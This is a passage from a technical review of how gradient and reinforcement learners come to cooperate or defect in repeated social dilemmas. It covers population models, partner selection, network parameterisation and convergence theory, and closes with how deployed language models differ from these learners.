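A pair with one strong reciprocator can also fail to sustain cooperation. Suppose a learner with p = 0.95 and q = 0.05 always plays one with p = q = 0.05. The second learner gains from cooperating. It mostly sees defection, so it mainly raises its q and ends up cooperating often without reciprocating. The first learner now gains from defecting, so its p starts to fall. Once that p drops below 0.5, the second learner no longer gains from cooperating, and both learners move toward defection.

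McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, tested whether changing partners prevents this. They simulated 1,000 learners playing a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator. Each learner had five adjustable numbers, which were the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy and the probability of cooperating in the opening round. In each encounter, two learners played about 10,000 rounds, and then each took one small step along its own payoff gradient.

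When the learners stayed in 500 fixed pairs, the average payoff settled slightly above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. A few pairs reached full cooperation. When every learner got a new random partner before each encounter, the average payoff first fell and then climbed to 3, the highest possible average. Reaching 3 took around 100,000 learning steps when the starting probabilities were concentrated near 0 and 1, and about a million when they were spread evenly.

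In this game, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, so it is not a donation game and the c/b threshold does not apply exactly. Reciprocators still make cooperation worthwhile for their partners.

The result does not depend on exact gradients. McAvoy and colleagues also tried learners that test a random nearby strategy against their current partner and keep it if it earns more, and these learners cooperated too. In another prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best by alternating who defects, large populations learned to take turns.

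Random partners are not always better, however. In the battle of the sexes game, two players do best if one consistently gives way to the other. Fixed pairs quickly settled who would give way, while learners with changing partners struggled to settle this.

### How cooperation spreads

To see the mechanism, McAvoy and colleagues restricted the learners to reactive strategies and tracked how the population was distributed over the values of p and q. After 400 steps, most learners were close to always-defect, but some remained near tit-for-tat. After 3,000 steps, a group of learners was moving away from defection. By 10,000 steps, most learners reciprocated cooperation and forgave some defections.

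A few reciprocators are present from the start, but at first most encounters are with players who do not reciprocate, so most steps lower cooperation. Once nearly everyone defects, the reciprocators have little left to lose, and they gain a lot from one another. In the donation game, the factor 1/(1 − r₁r₂) is about 10 when two players with a degree of reciprocity of 0.95 meet, and 1 when either meets a defector. A few meetings between reciprocators can therefore outweigh many with defectors. As the reciprocators become more cooperative, they give the defectors a reason to cooperate too.

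For an infinite population, McAvoy and colleagues replace the individual learners with a density ρ, which gives the share of the population near each strategy. It changes according to

∂ρ/∂t = −∇ · (ρv),

where v is the average gradient of a learner with a given strategy against partners from the current population, with a correction that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. The same equation describes a fluid carried along by a current, except that here the fluid itself determines the current. It works because two learners in an infinite population never meet twice. Their strategies stay statistically independent, and only the average effect of an encounter matters.

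McAvoy and colleagues sketch the derivation and solve the equation numerically. The solution closely matches a simulation with 1,000 learners. It also indicates that each learner needs only a limited number of steps, however large the population is.

They do not prove that the population must reach cooperation, and from some starting points it cannot. If everyone always defects, nobody gains by changing strategy, even with new partners. Two fixed partners who both start out always cooperating learn to defect, while two who start with tit-for-tat keep cooperating. So the initial level of cooperation does not determine the result, even for a pair.

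### Learners with different learning rates

In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, every learner plays all the others in each step, and then they all update at once. The population has 2,500 learners with reactive strategies, starting from random values of p and q. Both probabilities are kept between ε = 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small rate of error. The learning rate determines how far a learner moves along its gradient. Every learner had a rate of 0.2 in one simulation, while the rates in the other varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average.

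The population with equal rates ended at always-defect, with payoffs near zero. The population with varied rates approached generous tit-for-tat, with p = 0.999 and q close to 0.499. Each member of a population exactly at that point earns 0.499 per round, compared with 0.4995 if everyone cooperated as much as the model allows.

The difference develops over four stages.

1. Forgiveness collapses. The average degree of reciprocity starts at about zero, so cooperation does not pay, and both p and q fall. The fast learners soon reach the minimum q while the slow ones have barely moved. By the time the slow learners come down, they face mostly defectors. Against a population that always defects, q falls 999 times as fast as p, so slow learners that began with a high p keep it.
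2. Nobody forgives. Everyone is at the minimum q, and only p varies. The population with equal rates has the higher average p, but the one with varied rates has some learners with a much higher p.
3. The population moves. With equal rates, p falls until everyone always defects. With varied rates, learners build up near tit-for-tat and then begin to forgive, which draws the others after them. By step 5,800, every learner has the maximum p, and q averages 0.41.
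4. Forgiveness settles. As the average q nears 0.5, a few learners find it profitable to lower their p and exploit the rest. The others respond by forgiving less, and most of the exploiters return to full reciprocity.

The second stage largely decides the outcome. Wolfe and Plotkin switched the learning rates once everyone had reached the minimum q. The population that started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat under low, equal rates, and the population that started with equal rates still ended in defection under varied ones. Differences in learning rate matter because they preserve strong reciprocators through the first stage.

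The learners settle slowly. After 25,000 steps, one of the 2,500 learners was still exploiting the others. Wolfe and Plotkin continued with a representative sample of 125 learners for ten billion more updates at 100 times the earlier learning rates. These learners' strategies came very close to generous tit-for-tat but did not reach it.

They also varied the population size and the ratio of benefit to cost. Cooperation became more common as this ratio rose. Variation in learning rates made cooperation possible at lower ratios, although at some ratios no amount of variation was enough. Populations of ten had mixed outcomes, but with 1,000 learners the outcome was nearly certain on either side of a sharp boundary.

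McAvoy and colleagues, by contrast, found cooperation with equal learning rates. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute this result to the brief, random encounters in the earlier model. Randomness also helped in their own population with equal rates, which approached generous tit-for-tat when they added a little noise to each update. But 98.9% of isolated noisy pairs still fell below 5% cooperation.

But the infinite-population equation of McAvoy and colleagues averages over the random encounters and still leads to cooperation, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. The two models also differ in their payoffs, their starting strategies and how they handle steps that would take a probability outside its limits. No experiment in either paper separates these possible causes.

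### What Wolfe and Plotkin prove

Their first theorem starts from the second stage, when every learner is at the minimum q. Let s be a player's degree of reciprocity. To a learner who always defects, each partner gives an incentive to raise p that is proportional to (bs − c)(1 + s). This is positive if s is above c/b and negative if it is below. The theorem has two parts, both of which hold for any positive learning rates, equal or not:

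- If the average incentive across the population is positive, and q is held at its minimum, everyone reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps.
- Multiply each positive incentive by 1/(1 − (1 − 2ε)s)², the most that any learner's own reciprocity could magnify it. If the average is still negative, everyone reaches always-defect in a finite number of steps, even when q is free to change.

The proof of the first part relies on reciprocal learners giving more weight to reciprocal partners. If a pure defector gains by raising p, then everyone else gains at least as much. Everyone's p therefore rises, which strengthens the incentive to raise it again, until p reaches its maximum. The proof of the second part reverses this argument. A learner whose p is falling also has a reason to lower q, so q stays at its minimum without anyone holding it there.

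The two conditions leave a wide gap in which the theorem guarantees neither strategy. Suppose some learners have a degree of reciprocity of 0.8 and the rest always defect, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. The theorem guarantees tit-for-tat if the reciprocators make up more than about 48% of the population, and always-defect if they make up less than about 3.6%.

The guaranteed speed is also low. If the slowest learner has a rate of 0.01 and the average incentive is 0.1, the bound on the time to reach tit-for-tat is about a million steps.

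Holding q at its minimum is a serious restriction. As learners become reciprocal, they gain by forgiving more, so a real population would leave the minimum before reaching tit-for-tat. Neither simulated population met either condition when it entered the second stage. The one with equal rates met the condition for always-defect by step 1,900, after which its collapse was certain. The one with varied rates began to forgive before it met the condition for tit-for-tat. The theorem therefore covers the run that ended in defection but not the one that ended in cooperation.

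The second theorem shows that if all learners have the maximum p and c/b is less than 1 − 2ε, there is only one distribution of q at which no learner gains by changing its own q. In that distribution, every learner has q = 1 − c/b − ε, which is generous tit-for-tat. This strategy's degree of reciprocity is exactly c/b, so every strategy earns the same against it and the gradient is zero. The discussion of strategies that steer a learning partner explains how a fixed partner can exploit this property.

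This resting point does not always attract nearby populations. If every learner at generous tit-for-tat becomes slightly more forgiving, the degree of reciprocity drops below c/b and cooperating no longer raises a learner's payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin also prove that the population then never returns if all its members share the same strategy and learning rate η, with ηb no greater than (1 − c/b)². For their values of b and c, the condition holds for η up to 0.25, and they used 0.2.

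Recovery with varied rates has been simulated but not proved. In 500 trials with 250 learners each, random disturbances never permanently removed full reciprocity from populations with varied rates, while populations with equal rates failed to recover it in all of their 500 trials. There is also no proof that varied rates preserve enough reciprocity in the first stage, or that the population then moves to generous tit-for-tat.

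### Keeping partners who cooperate

The learners discussed so far respond to their partner's last move. A rule about who plays with whom can partly replace that response. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies learners that each have a single number x, the probability of cooperating in any round, so they can't reciprocate. Under a rule called Out-for-Tat, a learner keeps its partner only if both cooperated, and otherwise gets a new one at random from the population. The designers impose this rule, and the learners adjust only x.

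The learners play the donation game with c added to every payoff, which doesn't change the incentives. They use policy gradient, the kind of reward-based learning that Piche and colleagues applied to language models.

The incentive to cooperate in a two-round game can be derived in a few lines. Let y be the probability that a partner cooperates, and let μ and Var be the mean and variance of y across the population.

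1. Cooperating in the first round costs c.
2. After defecting in the first round, the learner gets a new partner, who cooperates with average probability μ.
3. After cooperating, the learner keeps the partner with probability y and otherwise gets a new one. The next partner cooperates with average probability E[y² + (1 − y)μ], which equals μ + Var.
4. First-round cooperation therefore brings in an extra b · Var in the second round.
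5. Cooperating in the second round costs another c, and there is no third round in which to recover it.

The total incentive is b · Var − 2c, and on average a learner's probability of cooperating changes at the rate

dx/dt = 2αx²(1 − x)²(b · Var − 2c),

where α is the learning rate.

The variance now has the role that reciprocity had before, because it measures how much cooperating raises the next partner's chance of cooperating. If half the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16, and cooperating in the first round raises that chance from 0.50 to 0.66. If everyone has the same x, the variance is zero. A partner who has just cooperated is then no more likely to cooperate again than a stranger is, so there is no benefit in keeping them and cooperation cannot grow.

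The opposite rule, under which players stay together only if both defected, gives the same incentive over two rounds, because cooperating lets a player leave a bad partner. Russell and colleagues prove that if partners always stay or always switch, the average dynamics lead to full defection from every starting density.

They also prove that if b · Var exceeds 2c at the start, cooperation rises under either selective rule but stops before it is complete. As everyone's x moves towards 1, the learners become more alike and the variance shrinks. The incentive reaches zero when the variance has fallen to 2c/b, and the population stays there. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, this variance is 0.067. If everyone fully cooperated, the variance would be zero and each learner would gain by defecting.

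How large must the benefit be? A probability between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so b · Var > 2c requires b > 8c. Russell and colleagues print b > 4c as a necessary condition for two rounds. That is true but too weak, since a ratio of 5 or 6 would meet it and still give no variance large enough. Less extreme populations need much more than 8:

| Starting population | Variance | b/c must exceed |
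|---|---|---|
| Nearly half always cooperate and nearly half always defect | Just under 0.25 | Just over 8 |
| Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 24 |
| Probabilities concentrated around 0.5 (a Beta(2,2) distribution) | 0.05 | 40 |
| Everyone identical | 0 | No ratio is enough |

The required ratio b/c is lower in longer games. For H rounds, the proof's lower bound on the total incentive is (H − 1)b · Var − Hc. At the maximum variance, this is positive when b/c exceeds 4H/(H − 1), which is 6 for three rounds and approaches 4 as the number of rounds grows. The printed ratio therefore fits the limit of this bound for long games, not the two-round game.

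The main simulations used b = 3 and c = 0.1, a b/c ratio of 30, with 1,000 learners and two rounds. They started from the Beta(2,2) distribution, for which the initial incentive is positive only if the ratio is above 40. Here the incentive is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, so the theorem does not predict any rise in cooperation. The simulated population still split into a group that defected and a group that cooperated.

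When cooperation emerges without enough initial variety, Russell and colleagues attribute it to the randomness of learning. Chance differences in rewards push learners' strategies apart. In another simulation, where everyone started at x = 0.5, a group of cooperators emerged only at the higher learning rates.

They add random noise to the average dynamics to describe this. The resulting equation matches the simulations well, though less well at high learning rates. They prove that cooperation initially rises if the incentive is positive and the learning rate is low enough. They also prove that at least one stationary distribution exists, but not that the population reaches such a distribution or that it contains much cooperation.

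### Populations that include people

None of these three papers proves a result for a population that includes people who do not follow gradients. The c/b condition still applies, because it depends only on the partner's current strategy. A gradient learner responds to a person playing a reactive strategy exactly as it would to a program with the same p and q. The open question is how the population as a whole develops when some members respond differently or not at all.

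McAvoy and colleagues simulated populations made up entirely of learners, which either followed gradients or tested random changes. In those populations, reciprocators got defectors to cooperate and then became more forgiving themselves. People who copy successful neighbours might speed this up or undo it, since populations of imitators may not settle.

In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, a person who never changes strategy is a player with a learning rate of zero. Their first theorem excludes such players, but the gradient formula still shows which way learners would move at first. Suppose all the learners always defect, and a few people have p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. Only these people cooperate with any frequency, so they largely determine whether a learner gains by raising p. At b = 1 and c = 0.5, a learner gains once these people make up about 2% of the population. If they had the same degree of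 reciprocity but the minimum q, they would have to make up about 48%.

People who always cooperate have the opposite effect, because they teach learners that they don't need to repay cooperation. Each one cancels the influence of about 17 of the forgiving reciprocators. These figures describe only the learners' first steps, and a proof would have to cover how the whole population changes after that.

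With partner selection, people who always defect can help keep the learners moving towards full cooperation. Suppose these people make up 10% of the population, and the learners already cooperate almost fully. The variance across the whole population is then about 0.09. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the incentive to cooperate is 0.27 − 0.2, which is still positive, so the learners would continue towards full cooperation instead of stopping short. Without the defectors, the variance would shrink as the learners became alike. This calculation assumes that the partner rule applies to people as well as programs, and that the defectors never change their behaviour.

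## What changes when a learner has very many parameters

The learners in the simulated populations adjusted at most five parameters each, while a language model has billions. We can see what the extra parameters change by writing learning as an equation for the strategy, in which the parameters enter through a single factor.

### From an algorithm to an equation

Suppose a learner cooperates with probability x and updates x by the rule that Barfuss and colleagues describe, which is the multiplicative weights algorithm with gains in place of losses. The learner multiplies each action's weight by e^(η × error), where the error is the temporal-difference error. This is the reward from the action plus the estimated value of what follows, minus the learner's earlier estimate.

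In a single round of the donation game with c = 1, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting. From x = 0.5, a learner with η = 0.1 moves to 1/(1 + e^0.1), which is 0.475. For small η, the change is close to η · x(1 − x) · Δ, where Δ is the payoff from cooperating minus the payoff from defecting. This formula also gives a fall of 0.025. As the steps shrink towards zero, the update becomes the replicator equation:

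dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ.

Assuming that a learner responds to average payoffs is an idealisation, as is assuming small steps. Suppose both players cooperate half the time, with b = 3 and c = 1, and the learner updates after two cooperative moves and two defections. Cooperating earns 0.5 on average and defecting earns 1.5. But in 5 cases out of 16, the learner by chance meets more cooperators when it cooperates than when it defects, which makes cooperation look better. With 100 moves of each kind, cooperation looks better in only about one in a million updates.

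The batch size is the number of interactions between updates. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) derives equations for several standard algorithms by taking the batch size to infinity, which removes all randomness. The resulting paths can settle at a fixed point, cycle or behave chaotically.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses equations of this kind to prove when cooperation is stable. The learners store a value for every action in every situation. They usually take the action with the highest value, but with probability ε they choose at random. A joint strategy is stable if, in every situation, the action it prescribes earns strictly more in the long run than any alternative. Small errors in the stored values then do not change which action ranks highest, so behaviour stays the same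 and the values return to their correct levels.

In the repeated donation game, this test selects a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different moves. Suppose both players use it and one defects once. The defector gains c immediately. In the next round both defect, so the defector loses b − c, and then both cooperate again. If δ is the weight a player gives to the next round's reward, the defector is worse off overall when δ(b − c) exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, this requires δ to be above one half.

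Two tit-for-tat players fail the same test. They have no reason to defect while both cooperate, but a learner that explores also learns which move is best after a defection. When δ is above c/b, cooperating always gives the highest payoff against tit-for-tat, so the learner stops retaliating and becomes an unconditional cooperator.

### What chance adds

A stable strategy is only useful if learners can reach it. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two value learners who remember one round of a prisoner's dilemma. When exploration is rare, only three strategies are stable if both players use them: always-defect; win-stay, lose-shift; and grim trigger, which cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. A single exploratory defection usually ends cooperation between two grim-trigger players for a long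 time, so only win-stay, lose-shift cooperates robustly.

Exploration makes cooperation harder to sustain. For the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, Barfuss and Meylahn's stability condition becomes δ > 0.5/(1 − ε)², where δ is the weight on the future and ε is the exploration rate. The weight must exceed about 0.62 at ε = 0.1 and 0.78 at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.3, no weight below 1 is enough.

They first removed chance by giving the learners exact averages. If each learner jumped straight to its best response, at most 1.6% of starting strategy pairs led to win-stay, lose-shift. When the learners instead took small steps from 250 random starting points, 40% to 50% of those points led to it, provided the learning rate and ε were both below about 0.1.

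They then reintroduced chance. Each learner kept its strategy fixed for a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, then updated it from what it had experienced. Over 80% of 1,000 runs reached win-stay, lose-shift, about twice the best figure without chance. These runs used a learning rate of 0.3. At that rate, learners with exact averages end up defecting from most starting points.

The batch learners needed around 100,000 rounds, compared with around a million for learners that updated after every round. But the two simulations also used different learning and exploration rates, so batching may not explain the whole difference.

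Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations push learners out of all three strategies, but less often out of win-stay, lose-shift. They have no theory of these fluctuations. Geng and colleagues provide part of one by showing that the random component of an update shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the batch size. They then work out how often chance moves learners between outcomes in a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other's move. In their example, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0.

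In the approximation for large batches, with a learning rate of 0.1, the rate of escape from defection falls as e^(−0.625B) and that from cooperation as e^(−40B), where B is the number of interactions in each batch. Chance therefore favours cooperation in this game, but the advantage matters less in practice as batches grow, because adding eight interactions to each batch makes an escape from defection about 150 times rarer.

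Noise can also favour defection. If a lone defector earned 3 and a lone cooperator earned −4, the same formula would give e^(−3.9B) for leaving defection and e^(−2.5B) for leaving cooperation. Learners would then spend more time defecting than cooperating.

### Adding a network

In all these models, the learner adjusts its probabilities or action values directly. A neural network instead adjusts parameters θ, and the strategy x depends on them. The Jacobian J shows how much each part of the strategy changes when each parameter changes slightly. The payoff gradient g shows how the player's payoff changes with each part of the strategy.

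1. Gradient learning changes the parameters in the direction Jᵀg.
2. A small change in the parameters changes the strategy by J times that change.
3. The strategy therefore follows dx/dt = JJᵀg.

This applies to policy gradient with any smooth network, because the average policy-gradient update is the gradient of expected reward. It requires accurate estimates of the advantage, and a second network that supplies those estimates can introduce its own errors.

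The softmax function, which turns two parameters, one for each action, into probabilities, provides a simple check. Raising the parameter for cooperation changes x at the rate x(1 − x), and raising the parameter for defection changes x at minus that rate. Squaring these rates and adding them gives JJᵀ = 2x²(1 − x)², the factor that Russell and colleagues derived for learners that choose partners. The replicator equation has x(1 − x) in its place, so the softmax and replicator learners move in the same direction at different speeds. The table compares them in the one-shot donation game with c = 1 and a learning rate of 1.

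| Starting x | Replicator factor | Softmax factor | Replicator time to reach 0.5 | Softmax time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.016 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 4.6 | 54 |

A softmax learner that starts out almost certain to cooperate can look settled for a long time even though it is moving toward defection.

With a larger network, JJᵀ for a single strategy variable is the sum, over all the parameters, of the squared effect of each parameter on x. A sum of squares can't be negative. In the one-shot donation game, g is −c, so

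dx/dt = −c × (sum of squares).

Extra parameters can make the probability of cooperation, x, fall faster or slower, but they cannot make it rise. If no parameter affects x, it stays constant. If the network computes the log-odds of cooperation as a sum of m parameters, the factor that scales the rate of change is m · x²(1 − x)². At the same learning rate, x then falls a million times as fast with a million parameters as with one.

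This argument assumes that the learner follows the gradient of its own payoff and treats its partner's behaviour as fixed. If two copies instead share one network, and the training algorithm counts the effect of each change to the network on both of them, then each copy's payoff is (b − c)x and cooperation rises. It rises because the algorithm is maximising a different quantity, whatever the size of the network.

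Random steps are another exception. If the log-odds of cooperation are −2, the probability of cooperation, x, is 11.9%. If the log-odds then move up or down by 1 with equal probability, the average x rises to 15.8%. The noise equation of Russell and colleagues includes a term for this effect, which raises average cooperation when x is below one half and lowers it when x is above.

Learners that store values don't follow a gradient. Geng and colleagues found that two such learners can keep cooperating in a one-shot donation game if they start with the same optimistic values and the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), about 0.42 for b = 3 and c = 1. While both cooperate, each rarely tries defection, so its estimate of defection's payoff rises slowly. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperation, both switch to defection together, get low payoffs, and soon switch back. At ε = 0.1,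 cooperation has the higher estimated value about 97% of the time. Geng and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, since defection would still give each learner a higher payoff.

### When parts of a strategy share parameters

A strategy for a repeated game has several parts, and in a network the same parameters usually affect more than one of them. JJᵀ is then a matrix whose off-diagonal entries measure how much learning about one part changes another. Because of these entries, a single probability can now move against its own gradient. Against a fixed partner, a sufficiently small step still cannot lower the learner's payoff, because the payoff changes at the rate gᵀJJᵀg, which is again a sum of squares.

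Consider a reactive learner among players who almost always defect, where the pressure on q is 999 times the pressure on p, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. Suppose that JJᵀ has 1 in each diagonal entry and a number k in the others. The following changes occur while q falls by 0.1:

| Link between p and q | Change in p | Effect on the degree of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (separate parameters) | −0.0001 | Rises by 0.1 |
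| k = 0.5 (responses move together) | −0.05 | Rises by 0.05 |
| k = −0.5 (responses move apart) | +0.05 | Rises by 0.15 |

In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, cooperation recovered because some learners kept a high p while their q collapsed. A positive link would lower those learners' p during the long period of defection, and a negative link would raise it. Two populations with the same game, payoffs and starting strategies could therefore reach different outcomes because their networks share parameters differently. This calculation covers only the first steps, and predicting what happens to a whole population would require a simulation.

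Extra parameters can also determine which outcome the players reach just by speeding up only one player's learning. In the first stag hunt above, cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates more than one third of the time. Suppose one player starts by cooperating 80% of the time and the other 10%. The first player learns to cooperate less and the second learns to cooperate more. If the second rises above one third before the first falls below it, both end up cooperating. Otherwise, both end up defecting.

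Geng and colleagues simulated learners that represented a strategy differently, as probabilities over 100 reactive strategies. Each agent adjusted these probabilities according to each strategy's long-run payoff, with b = 5 and c = 1. The population moved from always-defect through tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat. It then cycled endlessly between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a rule that does the opposite of the partner's last move, while cooperation stayed close to 100%. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners, which adjusted p and q directly, either ended up defecting or approached generous tit-for-tat. The models also differ in other ways, so the representation is only one possible reason for the different outcomes.

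### Simple games hidden behind networks

Some games look complicated in terms of network parameters but are simple in terms of the strategies those parameters produce. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, study a game in which one player tries to minimize a quantity L and the other tries to maximize it. L is convex-concave in the players' outputs, meaning it curves upwards or is flat in the first player's outputs and curves downwards or is flat in the second's. As a function of the parameters, L can have almost any shape.

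They assume that each output has its own separate parameters. JJᵀ then has zeros off the diagonal, and each output f of the minimising player follows

df/dt = −‖∇f‖² · ∂L/∂f,

where ‖∇f‖² is the sum of squares from before. The network changes the speed of each output but not its direction.

The usual proof of convergence, which shows that the distance to the equilibrium keeps shrinking, does not work when the speeds change. Flokas and colleagues repair it by dividing each small piece of the distance between the equilibrium output and the current one by the value of ‖∇f‖² at that point, so stretches where the network moves slowly count as longer. The speeds then cancel out of the rate at which this new distance changes, and because L is convex-concave, the distance never increases.

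For the distance to shrink to zero, the game must be strictly convex or strictly concave in at least one player's outputs. Otherwise, players can circle the equilibrium forever. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Gradient learners in a hidden version of this game always stay at the same adjusted distance from the equilibrium. Adding a small penalty that creates curvature makes them converge, though generally to the equilibrium of a slightly altered game.

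The starting point also matters, because gradient learning cannot move an output past a point where the parameters have no effect on it. If the equilibrium output is 0.5 and the network starts between two such points, at 0.6 and 0.8, it never reaches equilibrium.

Assuming separate parameters for every output is unrealistic for a language model. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and allows any number of players. Its method multiplies each gradient by a matrix P, chosen so that JPJᵀ is the identity matrix. This cancels the network's effect on the direction and speed of the strategy's movement, so the strategy moves exactly as if the player adjusted it directly.

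Their results cover hidden monotone games. Here g is the gradient of each player's loss, so players move against it. A game is monotone if, for any two combinations of strategies x and x′,

(g(x′) − g(x)) · (x′ − x) ≥ 0.

In a strongly monotone game, the left side must be at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance between x and x′. The expected squared distance to the equilibrium then shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps if gradients are noisy, and by at least a fixed percentage at every step if they are exact. These are the usual speeds for players without networks.

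Sakos and colleagues tested the correction in a game with 30 players, each deciding how often to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. A small network turned five parameters into a probability of going. The researchers ran 100 trials from random starting points. The corrected method converged quickly, but ordinary gradient descent did not reach the equilibrium.

Their theorems also require the parameters to retain a minimum influence over every part of the strategy. A probability cannot meet this condition at every setting of the parameters. If some change in the parameters could always raise x at or above a fixed rate, repeated changes would eventually push x above 1. The condition can therefore hold only in a limited region of parameter settings, and a proof for probabilities would have to show that training stays in that region.

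Even where these conditions hold, the equilibrium may not be desirable. In the one-shot donation game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the other player does, so g never changes and the left side of the inequality is always zero. The game is therefore monotone, but its only equilibrium is mutual defection. The stronger theorems don't cover the repeated donation game, because a strongly monotone game has only one equilibrium and the repeated game has both cooperative and uncooperative ones.

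### Networks wide enough to converge

A network might start training with enough influence over its outputs and then lose it. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that sufficiently wide networks avoid this in some games. The players again have directly opposed interests. The payoff has a strongly curved term for each player's own output and an interaction term that is linear in each player's output. Each player uses a two-layer network with random starting weights, and the players take turns updating by ordinary gradient steps.

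The proof has three parts:

1. Random matrix theory shows that, with high probability, a wide network starts out with a well-behaved JJᵀ, so that its outputs can move in every direction.
2. A bound on the total distance that the parameters travel shows that they stay near their starting values. J therefore changes little.
3. While J stays well behaved, the gradients can be small only near an equilibrium, so learning does not stall elsewhere.

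For any chosen ε > 0, the players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in which their combined possible gain from deviating is at most ε. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so each additional digit of accuracy takes about the same number of steps.

In this theorem, extra parameters help, but only in very large numbers. The required width grows roughly as n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the size of each input. For inputs of size 1,000, n³/d is a million with 1,000 examples and a billion with 10,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. Ordinary training, in which a single network minimises a single loss, needs a width that grows only in proportion to n.

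Taking turns also matters, because players who update simultaneously can diverge in games of this type. A language model has many more than two layers. In these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so convergence doesn't show whether learners would cooperate when both could gain.

### Games that defeat every reasonable method

Outside these special classes, there may be no acceptable point to converge to. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructs a game in which two players each control just one number. Player 1 chooses x, player 2 chooses y, and each tries to reduce its own loss. Near the point where both numbers are zero, the losses are approximately

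L₁ = −x²/2 + xy and L₂ = −y²/2 − xy.

Both gradients are zero only at this point, but each player can reduce its loss by moving away from it in either direction. Gradient learners spiral outwards from it. Further out, terms such as x⁶/6 make the losses very large and push the players back, so they keep moving within a bounded region without converging.

Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only where all gradients are zero and avoids points that are the worst nearby choice for everyone. In this game, every reasonable algorithm must either cycle or drive both players' losses to infinity. A single learner whose loss rises in every direction far from the origin cannot face this problem, because that loss has a lowest point.

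A learning algorithm can fail to reach an acceptable resting point even when the game has one. Letcher alters the game in a small region around zero so that its only resting point is a good one. The region can be made so small that a reasonable algorithm, starting from a given random distribution, misses it with probability as close to 1 as desired. In another game, between players with directly opposed interests, Letcher proves that many existing gradient methods, including some that take the other player's learning into account, almost always cycle when their learning rates are small enough.

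A game in which players choose parameters may have no Nash equilibrium, unlike the finite games in the earlier impossibility results, which always have one, though it may be hard to reach. Letcher's paper leaves open whether cycles like those in its examples arise in the high-dimensional games that machine learning researchers care about. Still, the examples mean that a convergence guarantee for large networks has to assume a property of the game that rules out such cases, as the hidden-game theorems do.

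### What a deployed language model does differently

The equations describe agents that start from some simple strategy, receive the payoffs of the game and keep adjusting. Language models differ from these agents at every stage, beginning with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text.

Pretraining gives the model a strategy before it plays any game. Barfuss and Meylahn's figure of 40% to 50% is a share of random starting points, so it doesn't give the probability that a pretrained model ends up cooperating. Pretraining also shapes J. A model that treats two situations as similar tends to change its behaviour in both when it trains on either. Training on customer complaints could change how it responds to a defection in a repeated game. For a model with billions of parameters, researchers would have to measure these links, because the theorems don't give their size or sign.

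Developers then commonly fine-tune the model on human judgements of its answers. The reward is now the raters' approval, or another model's prediction of it, and cooperating can earn a higher reward even when it costs the model's user money. By the same argument as before, more parameters cannot reverse the direction of learning, which is now towards whatever earns approval.

Fine-tuning often includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, which changes where learning stops. Suppose a model initially cooperates 90% of the time in the one-shot donation game, or at odds of 9 to 1. It trains on its own payoff with c = 1, minus a penalty of strength β. For the standard penalty, which measures how far the new probabilities diverge from the old ones, the best odds are 9 × e^(−1/β). The model ends up cooperating 77% of the time at β = 1 and 6% at β = 0.2. A developer could therefore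 see cooperation persist in a one-shot dilemma solely because of the penalty.

A model's weights usually stay fixed after release. Its learning rate in the equations is then zero, and its partner faces a fixed strategy that may depend on a long history. Wolfe and Plotkin's first theorem therefore does not apply to such models, just as it does not apply to people who never change strategy.

Developers may later train a new version of a model on records of the old version's conversations. This resembles the batch learning that Barfuss and Meylahn simulated, with a very long period of interaction between updates. If the batch contains millions of conversations, the chance fluctuations that helped their learners escape from defection could be far smaller. Every copy of the model also changes at once, whereas each learner in the previous section's populations had its own strategy.

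A model with frozen weights can still adapt within a conversation, because earlier moves are part of its input. For example, it might start to defect after its partner has defected several times. The parameters do not change, so JJᵀ does not govern this adaptation, and the equations don't imply that it raises the model's payoff. The model may be imitating a pattern in the text, following an instruction or working out the incentives. The record of moves is still enough to calculate regret, because the definition of regret doesn't depend on how a player chooses. But without a proof about how the model adapts, low regret in past conversations does not bound its regret in the next one.

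## Strategies that steer a learning partner

A player with a fixed strategy, such as a deployed language model, can shape how a learning partner comes to play. Some fixed strategies have guarantees that hold however the partner learns, while others work only on particular kinds of learner.

### A payoff relation that no partner can escape

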